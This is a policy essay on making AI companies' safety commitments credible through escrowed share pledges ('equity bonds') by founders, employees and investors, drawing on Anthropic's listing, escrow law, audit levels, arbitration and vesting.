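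Employees and investors both hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A but normally no votes. Investors had a little more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that investors with voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust's control, a key part of the old structure. Since the listing, the founders' 50.1% has outweighed everyone else's votes. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. A member of the public who pledged shares would have no control over a breach.

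Amazon and Google don't need a vote to make their views on a release known, because they have commercial influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 and at least $121.3 billion on Google's by July 2033. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through online marketplaces run by cloud providers.

But these contracts also weaken any pledge the two companies might make. If Anthropic skipped its tests and grew faster, it would probably buy more computing power from Amazon and Google, and they would keep the profits from those sales even if they forfeited their pledged shares. Both companies also compete with Anthropic in AI. Google would have to inspect Anthropic's unreleased models to protect its pledge properly, and Anthropic would have good reason to refuse to show them to a competitor.

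Venture funds and pension funds don't have that conflict, but they invest other people's money and generally have a legal duty to look after it. A manager who risked shares on a safety promise for nothing in return might well breach that duty. Letting the fund buy the shares at a discount would be a reasonable way to compensate it for the risk. The loss could still fall on pensioners who had never heard of the promise, and the same unfairness makes a bond covering all employees unattractive. Many venture funds also have to return their backers' money after about ten years, so they could not easily join a bond with no fixed end.

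The discount might be small. Suppose an investor puts in $5 billion, pledges a tenth of the shares and sees a 5% chance of losing them. The expected loss is $25 million, or half a percent of the investment. An investor who thought a breach likely would ask for a much larger discount, so its size would be some evidence of how far informed people trusted the promise. The investor might also charge for the risk of a wrongful finding and for being unable to sell the pledged shares.

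Even a small discount may be too much for a company that can raise money without one. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, although Anthropic had received other offers at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon got about 1.4% of the company for its money, compared with about 0.6% at the higher valuation. The difference can't be treated as the price of conditions, because Amazon also supplies computing power that Anthropic badly needs, but it suggests that Anthropic will give up a lot for a partner that brings something valuable. To earn a discount, an investor's safety pledge would also have to be valuable to Anthropic, perhaps by reassuring customers or regulators.

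The best argument for including investors is that they can afford to monitor the company. An investor with $1 billion pledged would save $20 million on average by cutting the chance of forfeiture from 4% to 2%, and could sensibly spend up to that amount on inspectors. But the investor, like employees, would lose money by reporting a breach that had already happened, so its inspectors shouldn't be relied on to report breaches, though they might be good at preventing them.

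### Conditions on new money

Investors can also influence a company by attaching conditions to money they have yet to provide. They already do this at Anthropic, although the known conditions are commercial. Rijo reports that contracts in the exhibits to the prospectus let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon announced that up to $20 billion of its future investment was "tied to certain commercial milestones".

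The exhibits also include a kind of financial penalty for misconduct. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash as rent for its chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13%. The higher rate adds $40 million a year in interest on every $1 billion of notes.

A safety condition could work much the same way. Google might hold back an instalment until Anthropic had published the results of six specified tests, or a lender might charge more interest after an untested release. Neither arrangement would need an escrow agent or require investors to risk shares they already owned. But the cost would fall on the company and therefore on all its owners. A founder who owned 1.4% of the company would bear only $14 million of a $1 billion penalty, but could lose the full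 $1 billion under a bond.

Revenue is easier to measure than safety, because auditors already check it and both sides know roughly what it means. Anthropic also blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. Google can withhold its money without outsiders knowing the targets, but a safety condition meant to reassure the public would have to be public.

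### The shares Anthropic has already set aside

Anthropic has a large block of stock that might seem suitable for a safety bond. In October 2026 it created the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund with 846.8 million Class N shares, which represented 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the money could go to non-profits or directly to groups of people, and gives the effect of AI on workers as an example of a problem the fund might address. The board can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline.

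No safety commitment affects what happens to these shares. They also belong to a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic would enforce the penalty against itself. A new contract could name a trigger and move the shares to an independent escrow agent, but the founders would still have nothing personal at stake, because the shares are already meant for the public benefit. If a breach sent them to a different charity, the loss would fall only on the people the Fund would otherwise have helped.

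The Fund would make more sense as a beneficiary. Anthropic could bind itself to add 2% of the company to the Fund after each breach, rather than just having the option to do so as the company grows. If the Fund were independent, this would dilute every other shareholder by about 2%. A founder with $20 billion in shares would lose about $400 million, and the shareholders together would lose about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion listing valuation. That would deter only breaches that raised the company's value by less than about 2%, and much of the cost would fall on employees and investors who had no say. Founders could add to the penalty by pledging their own shares.

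But as long as Anthropic owns the Fund, adding shares to it only moves them within the company, and the other shareholders lose nothing until the Fund gives the shares away. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the Fund's governance in the coming months, so it could still put the Fund under independent control.

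## Holding the shares, judging a breach and disposing of what is forfeited

The contract for an equity bond can take many of its terms from existing share escrows, which are familiar to lawyers. But lawyers have almost no experience deciding whether an AI company has broken a safety commitment, or who should get the founder's shares if it has, so whoever drafts the contract will have to work out those terms.

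### Escrows already in use

Most sales of private companies involve an escrow. The buyer pays part of the price to an agent, who typically holds it for a year or more in case the business has problems the seller didn't disclose. SRS Acquiom's *Deal Terms Insights* found at least one escrow or similar holdback in 93% of the deals that closed in 2022. The median amount in 2025 was 10% of the deal's value, according to Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026). The founder in the earlier example pledges the same fraction, $1 billion out of $10 billion of shares. Business owners are evidently used to putting a tenth of the sale price at risk to back a promise, though usually for much less than five years.

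These escrows exist mainly to compensate the buyer, so they are smaller when an insurer covers the buyer's losses instead. Fasken gives a median of 11.1% for deals without insurance and 2.8% for deals with it. An equity bond, by contrast, has to make the pledger bear the loss. A founder who could insure the shares against forfeiture would have little to fear from breaking the promise, so the contract should forbid such insurance.

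Securities regulators also use escrow when small companies first sell shares to the public. NASAA's *Statement of Policy Regarding Promotional Shares* (2023), written by an association of state and provincial regulators, applies to promoters, the insiders who set up a company and often bought their shares at a low price. A regulator can make them deposit all their shares in escrow except the number their money would have bought at 85% of the public price. If they paid $1 each for 100 shares and the public pays $10, they deposit 88 and hold the other 12 outside escrow. The founders of a frontier AI company, who paid next to nothing, would have to deposit nearly all their shares.

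In practice these rules don't reach companies of that size. Canada's version, CSA's *National Policy 46-201* (2025), generally exempts companies worth at least $100 million after listing. NASAA's model agreement ends once federal law exempts the shares from state registration, as it does for shares on the main American exchanges. The rules also don't confiscate anything for misconduct. NASAA's rule for a company sold or wound up during the escrow comes closest. Shareholders divide the proceeds according to what they paid for their shares until the public investors have their money back, so promoters who paid almost nothing get very little.

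Blank-cheque companies come closer to what a bond needs. These are shells that raise money from the public and then look for a private business to merge with. The sponsor, who organises the shell, typically gets about a fifth of the shares for a nominal sum. In some mergers the sponsor agrees to forfeit part of them unless the share price reaches a set level by a set date. Anyone can look up a share price, so there is little room to dispute whether the condition was met. A safety bond would need a very different trigger, but the sponsor, much like the founder, loses shares if a stated condition isn't met.

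### From signing to a disputed breach

The founder, the company and the escrow agent would sign the contract. The founder would move the shares into the agent's account and sign the papers for any later transfer in advance, so that a transfer after a breach wouldn't need the founder's cooperation. The company would tell its registrar, which keeps the list of shareholders, to block any other transfer. NASAA's model agreement requires this instruction.

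Founders can usually still vote their shares while they are in escrow. CSA's policy allows this, and so does NASAA's model agreement, except in a vote on giving public investors worse terms when the company is sold. A safety bond could allow it too with little downside, which would make the bond much easier for founders to accept.

Dividends need more care, because a company can use them to move value out of the pledged shares. If a company worth $500 billion paid out $100 billion, the founder's $1 billion of shares would fall to about $800 million. A founder who received the dividend in cash would have got back $200 million of the pledge without anyone agreeing to release it. CSA's policy lets holders take their dividends. Under the Alaska Administrative Code's *Escrow and lock-in of promotional shares*, the agent also holds cash dividends and pays them out only as it releases the shares,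 unless a majority of the independent directors approve the dividends. A bond should follow Alaska's rule, perhaps with an exception for small regular dividends. Any new shares from a stock split should also go into escrow, as they do under all these rules, because a ten-for-one split would otherwise free nine tenths of the pledge.

A founder can also avoid part of the loss by borrowing against the escrowed shares. CSA's policy bans derivatives on escrowed shares but lets holders use the shares as security for a bank loan, as long as the shares stay in escrow if the bank seizes them. Suppose the founder borrowed $600 million on terms that let the bank recover its money only from the pledged shares. Forfeiture would then cost the founder $400 million, and the bank would lose the rest. NASAA's model agreement forbids such loans, and a bond should too.

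If someone believes the company has broken its promise, they send the agent and the founder a notice with the evidence. The agent transfers the shares to the beneficiary unless the founder objects within a set period, perhaps 30 days. If the founder objects, the agent freezes the shares until a judge of some kind has decided. The freeze has to continue even past the date on which the founder was due to get the shares back, or the founder could keep them by prolonging the dispute until then. Buyers and sellers of companies commonly use a similar procedure.

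The contract must also name who may send a notice. If only the company can, it probably never will. The agent is a poor candidate because escrow agents avoid taking sides. Alaska's rule makes the company and the depositors cover an agent's legal costs, including the cost of handing a dispute to a court, unless the agent broke the agreement. An independent trustee with a fixed fee and no claim on the shares would be a better choice.

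Delay normally favours the founder, but a bond can be designed so that it doesn't. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported serious non-performance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Similarly, a bond could transfer the shares to the beneficiary 60 days after an auditor reported a breach, unless an arbitrator stopped the transfer. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such mechanisms should have an off switch, because a powerful state might abuse it, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous. An off switch seems worth having for an equity bond, provided the company's board doesn't control it.

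### Waiting out the escrow, outgrowing it or taking it back

As described earlier, Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow: a state can wait for its assets to be returned, outgrow them or seize them. The second is less of a problem for a company, because its pledged shares gain value as it grows.

The problem of waiting applies fully to companies, and returning the shares in stages would make it worse. Under CSA's policy, an established company's insiders get a quarter of their shares back on listing and the rest in three equal parts over 18 months. On a similar schedule, a $1 billion pledge would be down to $250 million for the last few months. A bond should return all the shares at once, preferably after an event instead of on a fixed date. One suitable event would be the introduction of a law that required the same tests and carried a serious penalty, since the bond would then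 add little.

A company can't take the shares back by force, but it could get around the forfeiture in other ways. It could move its business into a new company and leave the agent holding shares in an empty one. It could merge with a larger company. Under CSA's policy, insiders who swap escrowed shares for those of a company big enough to be exempt get the new shares free of escrow, and a bond would need the opposite rule. The board could also give the founder $1 billion of new shares to replace the ones lost. A contract can forbid all of this, but the ban on replacement shares would be hard to enforce, because a generous pay award two years later might not look like a refund.

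As a partial remedy for seizure, Patell and Guest suggest letting whoever holds the assets destroy them as soon as a violation begins, so that an aggressor has to attack its victim and the escrow at the same time. Transferring the shares immediately would give some of the same protection against a reorganisation, but would leave the founder no time to object. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the shares at once, along with anything the company issues in exchange for them.

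### Acts, procedures and harms as triggers

A bond could be triggered by something the company does, a procedure it skips or harm its model causes. The public cares most about harm, and a harm trigger would cover dangers that nobody thought to list in the contract, but it would be a very weak deterrent. In the earlier example, an untested release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. If only the disaster triggers forfeiture, the chance of forfeiture can't be higher than that. Even a founder who had pledged every share would then be deterred only from breaches that raised the company's value by less than about 0.1%. The shares would also probably be worthless by the time the founder lost them. And a harm trigger would punish a careful but unlucky company more than a careless but lucky one.

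A trigger based on an act, such as releasing a model before publishing six specified test results, takes effect whether or not anyone gets hurt. Outsiders can see a public release, so a breach is likely to be detected. The difficulty is in defining "release" and "model". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer usually has many versions of its models at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An inspection can clear the best-known version and miss a riskier one. Changing a filter or giving a model access to a new tool can also make it more dangerous, even if the model itself stays the same. The contract therefore has to state whether a preview for 50 customers counts as a release and how big a change makes a model new.

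Procedures happen inside the company, where breaches are harder to see. A company could also keep its promise while following the procedure badly, for example by running all six tests with so little effort that they found nothing.

The most practical trigger may combine an act with a procedure, so that the founder forfeits the shares if the company releases a model without a signed certificate from an independent auditor that the six tests were done properly. The auditor then decides whether the tests were good enough before any breach has occurred, and the agent later has only to compare the date of the certificate with the date of the release. This gives the auditor considerable power to delay a product by being slow or too cautious, so the contract would need a deadline and a way to replace the auditor.

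### Fixing the wording on a date

A company can drop a central promise through its own proper procedure, as Anthropic did in its 2026 revision. The bond contract should therefore attach the promise as a dated schedule. If the contract protected the company's safety policy "as amended", the board could release the shares by editing the policy.

Outsiders often can't tell why a company has revised its safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs over time without clear justification. They note that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, it is difficult to distinguish a sensible adaptation from a retreat. They also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. A bond can't enforce such a promise until the safeguard is defined, so it should cover only what the company can already describe.

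Tests go out of date, however, and a model might pass all six listed tests while being dangerous in a way that a newer test would reveal. The contract could allow changes in the way that escrow rules for small companies do. CSA's policy makes an amendment invalid unless the securities regulators approve it, and NASAA's model agreement requires the regulators' written consent. No regulator has that role for AI safety promises, so the contract would have to appoint someone, such as the auditor, who could approve a replacement test if it was at least as demanding. The company might also be allowed to withdraw from the promise on a year's notice, with the shares at risk until the year was over. It could then correct a mistake, but could not abandon the promise as soon as a rival caught up.

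### What an outsider can verify

Whether a trigger works depends on what someone outside the company can find out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each giving auditors deeper access than the last. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
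| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Skipped steps in the releases examined; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

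At the lowest level the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so their report would be a poor basis for a $1 billion forfeiture. The moderate level is enough for a bond on public releases. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a finding at that level, in which the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A promise about what the company trains or uses in secret needs at least the third level, which Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

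Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A $1 million audit costs a thousandth of the founder's pledge. If a breach raised the company's value by 20% and carried a 10% chance of forfeiture, the bond couldn't work even if the founder pledged every share. If the audit raised that chance to 50%, pledging a third of the shares would be enough.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An auditor's certificate should therefore cover one version of one model.

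### Board, auditor, arbitrator or court

The company's directors know the most and could decide within a week. But they may have approved the release themselves, and they would be deciding whether a colleague loses $1 billion. The conflict is worse where founders elect some of the directors, as at Anthropic. A board could reasonably be responsible for reporting a breach, but it shouldn't be able to rule that there wasn't one.

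Auditors are better placed to establish the facts, but making them the judge could damage the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with the company, interview its staff and give it the chance to fix problems before the results come out. Staff will be less open if an honest answer could cost their chief executive a fortune. An auditor that hopes the company will hire it again also has a reason to be lenient. For audits at the moderate level, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw their income from several sources, disclose the terms of their engagement and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. From the third level up, they want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. A bond with $1 billion at stake probably needs an auditor paid that way whatever the level of the audit.

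Courts are independent and can force a company to hand over documents. But they are slow, their hearings are usually public, and few judges know how to test an AI model. A court may also refuse to enforce a forfeiture that it regards as a penalty.

An arbitrator, a private judge both sides accept, avoids some of these problems. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argues that complex contracts always have gaps, because the parties can't foresee everything and misjudge some of what they do foresee. He suggests that knowledgeable third parties, such as arbitrators, can fill the gaps without ending the relationship. A panel with a lawyer and two people who understand model testing could decide whether a preview for 50 customers was a release, and could hear confidential evidence in private. The parties should choose the panel when they sign, because after a breach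 the founder will want the most sympathetic arbitrators.

The best arrangement is probably for an auditor to report the facts, arbitrators to decide whether they amount to a breach, and courts to enforce their decision if someone refuses to comply.

### The price of a wrongful forfeiture

Any judge will sometimes be wrong. If a founder who keeps the promise has a 2% chance each year of losing the shares by mistake, the chance of losing them within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. On a $1 billion pledge that is an expected loss of $96 million, for which the founder will want compensation. The company could pay the founder a fee of around $20 million a year, which is trivial for a business worth $500 billion. The fee wouldn't weaken the deterrent as long as the founder couldn't get a larger fee by breaking the promise.

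Mistakes also weaken the deterrent directly, because a founder who may lose the shares anyway has less reason to behave. Let *q* be the chance of forfeiture if the company keeps its promise. As before, *p* is the chance if it breaks the promise, *g* the proportional gain from doing so and *f* the fraction of shares pledged. The founder keeps the promise if (1 + *g*)(1 − *pf*) ≤ 1 − *qf*, which rearranges to

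*f* ≥ *g*/(*p*(1 + *g*) − *q*).

Suppose a breach brings a 20% gain and has a 50% chance of leading to forfeiture. The founder had to pledge a third of their shares when mistaken forfeiture was impossible, but has to pledge about 40% when its probability, *q*, is 9.6%.

A stricter standard of proof would lower both *p* and *q*. Suppose it cut *q*, the chance of a wrongful forfeiture, to 2% over the five years, but also cut *p*, the chance of a justified one, from 50% to 40%. The required pledge would rise to about 43% of the founder's shares, but an honest founder with $10 billion would see the expected loss from mistakes fall from about $380 million to about $87 million. Founders who intend to keep their word should therefore prefer the stricter standard, even though it requires a larger pledge. But if the standard were so strict that *p* fell to 20%, the founder would have to pledge about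 91% of their shares, and below about 18% no pledge would be large enough.

### Who gains when shares are cancelled

Cancelling forfeited shares moves their value to the other shareholders. If a company has 100 shares and cancels 10, each remaining share goes from 1/100 of the company to 1/90, an increase of 11.1%. The other shareholders gain overall unless the breach and its consequences reduce the company's value by 10% or more.

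The effect is small for a single founder's pledge. The $1 billion is 0.2% of the $500 billion company, so everyone else's shares gain about 0.2%. A joint pledge could have a much larger effect. Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company. If they pledged and forfeited all of it, and the company cancelled the shares, about $150 billion would pass to the other shareholders at the listing valuation. If the breach had also raised the company's value by 20%, each remaining share would be worth a third more than before. Employees and investors would then have a strong reason to press for the release that the bond was meant to prevent.

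In blank-cheque companies the same effect is an advantage, because the sponsor loses shares when the share price falls short, and the cancellation benefits the investors who were disappointed by that price. But most of the people an AI company endangers are not its shareholders, so they would not gain from the cancellation.

Returning the shares to the company has the same effect as cancelling them, but it also lets the board give them to employees or even back to the founder.

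### Choosing a beneficiary

Giving the forfeited shares to someone outside the company avoids enriching the other shareholders, but that person then profits from a breach. Williamson describes this danger in ordinary trade. A supplier who holds a customer's bond can contrive a breach by withholding information, or by doing only the minimum the contract demands, and then keep the bond on a technicality. He illustrates the problem with a king who must offer one of two equally loved daughters as a hostage. The king should send the one the other side will find less attractive, because her captor will have less reason to keep her.

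Shares are a bad hostage by that standard, since almost anyone would want $1 billion of them. Suppose the beneficiary is a safety organisation that also runs one of the six tests. It could deliver its results late and force the company to choose between a costly delay and a breach that would make the organisation rich. Williamson adds that people who post a bond will demand better terms if they fear the other side will seize it unfairly, so a greedy beneficiary makes the bond more expensive even if it never misbehaves.

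A rival AI company would be the most dangerous recipient of forfeited shares. It has the expertise and the motive to find breaches, but it would have just as much motive to invent them. It would also acquire a stake in its competitor. The advantage is that founders would hate losing shares to a rival, so a smaller pledge could deter them. Suppose a founder minds losing a dollar to the rival as much as losing $1.50 to anyone else. With a 20% gain and even odds of forfeiture, the pledge needed falls from a third of their shares to 22%. But founders who think a rival's success would be dangerous for the world are unlikely to agree to finance it, and the public might not want them to.

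A fund for victims seems fairer. It would combine what Raub calls the binding and compensating effects of a hostage, which deters the person who posts it and repays anyone harmed if deterrence fails. But most breaches of a testing promise would have no victims, so the fund would have to keep the money for a later accident. It should sell the shares immediately, because the accident might ruin their price. $1 billion could be very useful after a small accident, but it would cover only five cents of every $100 of damage in the earlier example's $2 trillion disaster.

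Charities are easier to find than victims. But a founder who admires the charity will mind the forfeiture less, and a charity that expects to receive the shares may allege breaches that didn't happen. Choosing the charity by lot after the forfeiture would reduce both problems. If the contract listed 1,000 charities of many kinds, a $1 billion forfeiture would be worth only $1 million on average to each before the draw, hardly enough to pay for a campaign against the company. The national treasury would have even less reason to make false allegations, because $1 billion is a tiny part of a large country's budget.

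A beneficiary with no motive to cheat also has no motive to look for breaches, so the contract has to pay someone else to look. Brundage and colleagues' highest audit level includes rewards for whistleblowers who disclose theft or computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. A bond could set aside 1% of the forfeited shares for whoever provided the decisive evidence. If the forfeited shares were worth $1 billion, the reward would be $10 million, enough to make up for a lost career at most companies, though perhaps not for an early employee with far more than that in company stock. It is also enough to tempt someone to fabricate evidence, so the contract should pay the reward only after the arbitrators have ruled and any appeal is over.

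## Vesting, holdback and clawback

A founder who already owns $1 billion of shares can put them into escrow immediately. Employees receive their shares over several years and often sell them as they go, so how much they can lose under a contract depends heavily on when a breach is discovered. This matters for the few employees who might lose shares because of their own conduct, such as those who certify safety test results.

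### One grant from award to sale

Suppose a company grants a newly hired safety tester 4,800 shares worth $100 each, and 100 of them vest every month for four years. After two years, 2,400 have vested. The company has withheld 960 of these to pay the tester's income tax at 40%, the tester has sold 440, and the other 1,000 are in a brokerage account. The share price is still $100. The company then discovers that the tester falsified a result in the first year.

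The 2,400 unvested shares, worth $240,000, are the easiest for the company to take. Under most share plans, unvested shares lapse when an employee leaves for any reason, so the company only has to dismiss the tester, who would then have to sue to get them back.

The 1,000 vested shares belong to the tester, and the company can take them only if the original contract provided a way. One way is a holdback, in which vested shares stay with the company or an escrow agent for a further period. Another is a repurchase right, which lets the company buy the shares back at a set price, often what the employee paid. A repurchase right is weaker because it is of little use once the tester has sold the shares. A private company can usually block a sale, but a listed company's employees can generally sell within seconds.

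The 440 sold shares now belong to good-faith buyers, so the company can only claim money from the tester. It would have to win a lawsuit and then collect from someone who may have spent the proceeds or moved abroad. If the shares have tripled since the sale, the contract also has to specify whether the tester owes the $44,000 they received or the shares' current value of $132,000. The remaining $96,000 went to the tax authorities, and the tester may never get it back.

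A company's right to repurchase shares can make vested stock options worthless, as former Skype employees learned in 2011. Microsoft had agreed to buy Skype for $8.5 billion, and Yee Lee, a manager who had left after about a year, expected to profit from his vested options, which gave him the right to buy shares at a fixed price. But if an employee resigned, Skype's terms let the company buy back their shares at the price they had paid. Someone who used an option to buy a $10 share for $1 could then have to sell it back for $1 and make nothing. Lee had done nothing wrong, but he lost his gains because he resigned.

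The case caused an outcry because people in Silicon Valley generally assume that vested shares are theirs to keep. OpenAI's exit terms alarmed its staff for a similar reason in 2024. An equity bond could include the same right to buy vested shares from a tester who falsified results, but this should be written plainly in the grant, with that conduct as the only trigger. The right should belong to an outside beneficiary, since Skype's remaining owners gained from every share the company took back.

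### Deferred pay as a bond

Edward Lazear explained in *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) how withheld pay can serve as a bond. A firm pays its workers less than they produce when they are young and more than they produce when they are old. After ten years of producing $100,000 a year and earning $90,000, a worker has forgone $100,000, ignoring interest, and will not recover it if the firm dismisses them for slacking. This also explains why firms want a fixed retirement age, since the oldest workers are paid more than they produce and would otherwise stay on.

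A new worker hasn't yet built up anything to lose. Akerlof and Katz examine what an employer can do about this weakness if it can't ask for a bond at the start. The cheapest solution in their basic model is to promise every worker a premium at the end of their career, equal to the bond the employer would otherwise have demanded, which was $10,000 in the earlier example. A worker who posts a bond gets their own money back for behaving well, but the premium costs the employer $10,000 per worker even if everyone behaves perfectly.

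Akerlof and Katz also suggest starting new workers in jobs that are easy to monitor and moving them to more responsible ones as their deferred pay builds up. An AI company could do this quite cheaply by letting people certify safety tests only once they had built up a substantial holdback.

An unvested grant puts less at stake than its face value. The tester could lose all $480,000 on the first day, but that is mostly pay for work the tester hasn't done yet. Dismissal costs the tester the difference between this job and the next one. If a rival would offer a grant of $450,000, the loss is only $30,000.

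Employees who joined before a steep rise in the share price have far more to lose by forfeiting unvested shares. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion shortly before its first employee share sale in May 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Ignoring dilution, a grant made at the earlier valuation would have become about 26 times as valuable, and a rival is unlikely to compensate an employee for the full value of the unvested part. How strongly ordinary vesting deters misconduct therefore depends largely on when an employee joined.

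Akerlof and Katz assume that employers are honest and never dismiss anyone they haven't caught slacking. In practice, a company that cancels an employee's unvested shares saves money, so it has a motive to find fault. Giving the forfeited shares to an outside beneficiary would remove that motive.

### What vesting costs someone who objects

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. He had been there for four months, and employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Coxon therefore gave up all his Anthropic equity, although he still had some from his previous employer, OpenAI. Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but Mills points out that they had worked there for years and their equity had presumably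 vested.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, so a safety bond would probably have taken nothing from anyone in his case. He lost his shares under ordinary vesting because he left, and would have kept them if he had stayed another two months and said nothing. The loss made his warning more credible, as he pointed out: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But a company that wants to hear about safety problems shouldn't make its newest staff give up so much equity to raise them publicly.

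OpenAI removed its six-month wait, or vesting cliff, in December 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company wanted to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any shares. If a four-year grant vests monthly from the first day, someone who leaves after four months keeps a twelfth of it.

A badly drafted safety holdback could make this problem worse. If people lost their held-back shares whenever they left, someone who had worked at the company for five years would have even more to lose by objecting than Coxon did. The contract should release the shares on the same dates whether the holder stays, resigns or is fired, and the holder should forfeit them only for the breach specified in the contract.

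### Selling before the harm appears

A holdback also has to last long enough for someone to discover the breach. A falsified test might come to light only when the model fails in use a year later, and by then the people responsible may have sold their shares.

Employees of AI companies have been able to sell large amounts of stock before their companies go public. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $10.3 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion, and they sold $6.6 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). About 600 people took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) reports. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years.

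In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion more of shares from current and former staff, this time with its own money and at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Anthropic held a sale early in 2026, but its staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. Some may have preferred to wait for the listing.

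These tender offers were a good opportunity to set up a holdback, because a private company largely controls whether its employees can sell. OpenAI could have required employees who sold in August to put a tenth of the proceeds, about $700 million in total, into escrow for three years. Many would probably have accepted, since the alternative was to wait for a listing with no fixed date. OpenAI can still do this in future tender offers, but it will lose most of that leverage once its shares trade on an exchange.

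Anthropic's listing has already weakened the company's control over share sales. About 5,300 employees held shares worth a combined $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). According to Canelakes, lock-ups stop most holders from selling for up to 180 days and the founders for up to 365. Both periods can end early after the company publishes certain quarterly results, and the founders may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

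Many of these shares can be sold much sooner. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found in the prospectus that non-founder directors and officers, and current and former staff, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the listing price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the prospectus capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. Four further releases to various holders between 15 December and 2 February bring the total to about 1.6 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion that Anthropic (2026) sold in the offering.

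Companies and their banks use lock-ups to keep heavy selling from depressing the share price. A lock-up only delays a sale, and nobody forfeits anything if the company breaks a safety promise. Because of the lock-up, Anthropic's founders could pledge shares now without giving up much freedom to sell during the first year. They might need the banks' permission, because lock-ups often forbid transfers as well as sales.

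The length of the delay makes a large difference to deterrence. Suppose 60% of breaches would eventually lead to forfeiture if the shares were still in escrow. Suppose also that half of those come to light within a year, half of the rest in the following year, and so on. An escrow that lasts six months after the breach catches only about 18% of breaches. One that lasts a year catches 30%, and one that lasts three years catches about 53%. If a breach would raise the company's value by 20%, the formula used earlier gives the fraction of shares that someone would have to pledge in each case:

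| Time in escrow after the breach | Chance of forfeiture | Shares needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 18% | 95% |
| One year | 30% | 56% |
| Three years | 53% | 32% |

The holding period should restart with each model release. Anthropic's lock-ups run from the date of the prospectus, 18 November 2026, so they will have ended for most holders by the time it releases a model in June 2027.

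People who know about a breach may also rush to sell before others find out. Anthropic considered making rank-and-file employees sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Under such a plan, employees fix the dates and amounts of their sales in advance, while they have no inside information. This would stop them from selling everything the day they learned of a breach. But the scheduled sales would normally continue, so a safety contract should suspend them as soon as someone gives notice of a breach.

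### An account that outlasts the job

Economists have designed a form of executive pay that deals with a similar delay. Chief executives can sometimes raise the share price for a while by cutting useful spending or changing the accounts, then sell before the price falls back. *Dynamic CEO compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) proposes putting the chief executive's pay into an escrowed account of cash and company shares, with a set proportion kept in shares. The account releases its contents gradually, including after the chief executive has left.

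A 2011 draft by Edmans and colleagues gives an example of how shares can motivate a chief executive. The executive's pay is $10 million, $6 million of it in shares, and they can either take a week's holiday or work on a project that would raise the company's value by 10%. The holiday is worth 6% of their pay to them, or $600,000. The project would raise the value of their shares by the same amount, which is just enough to keep them at work.

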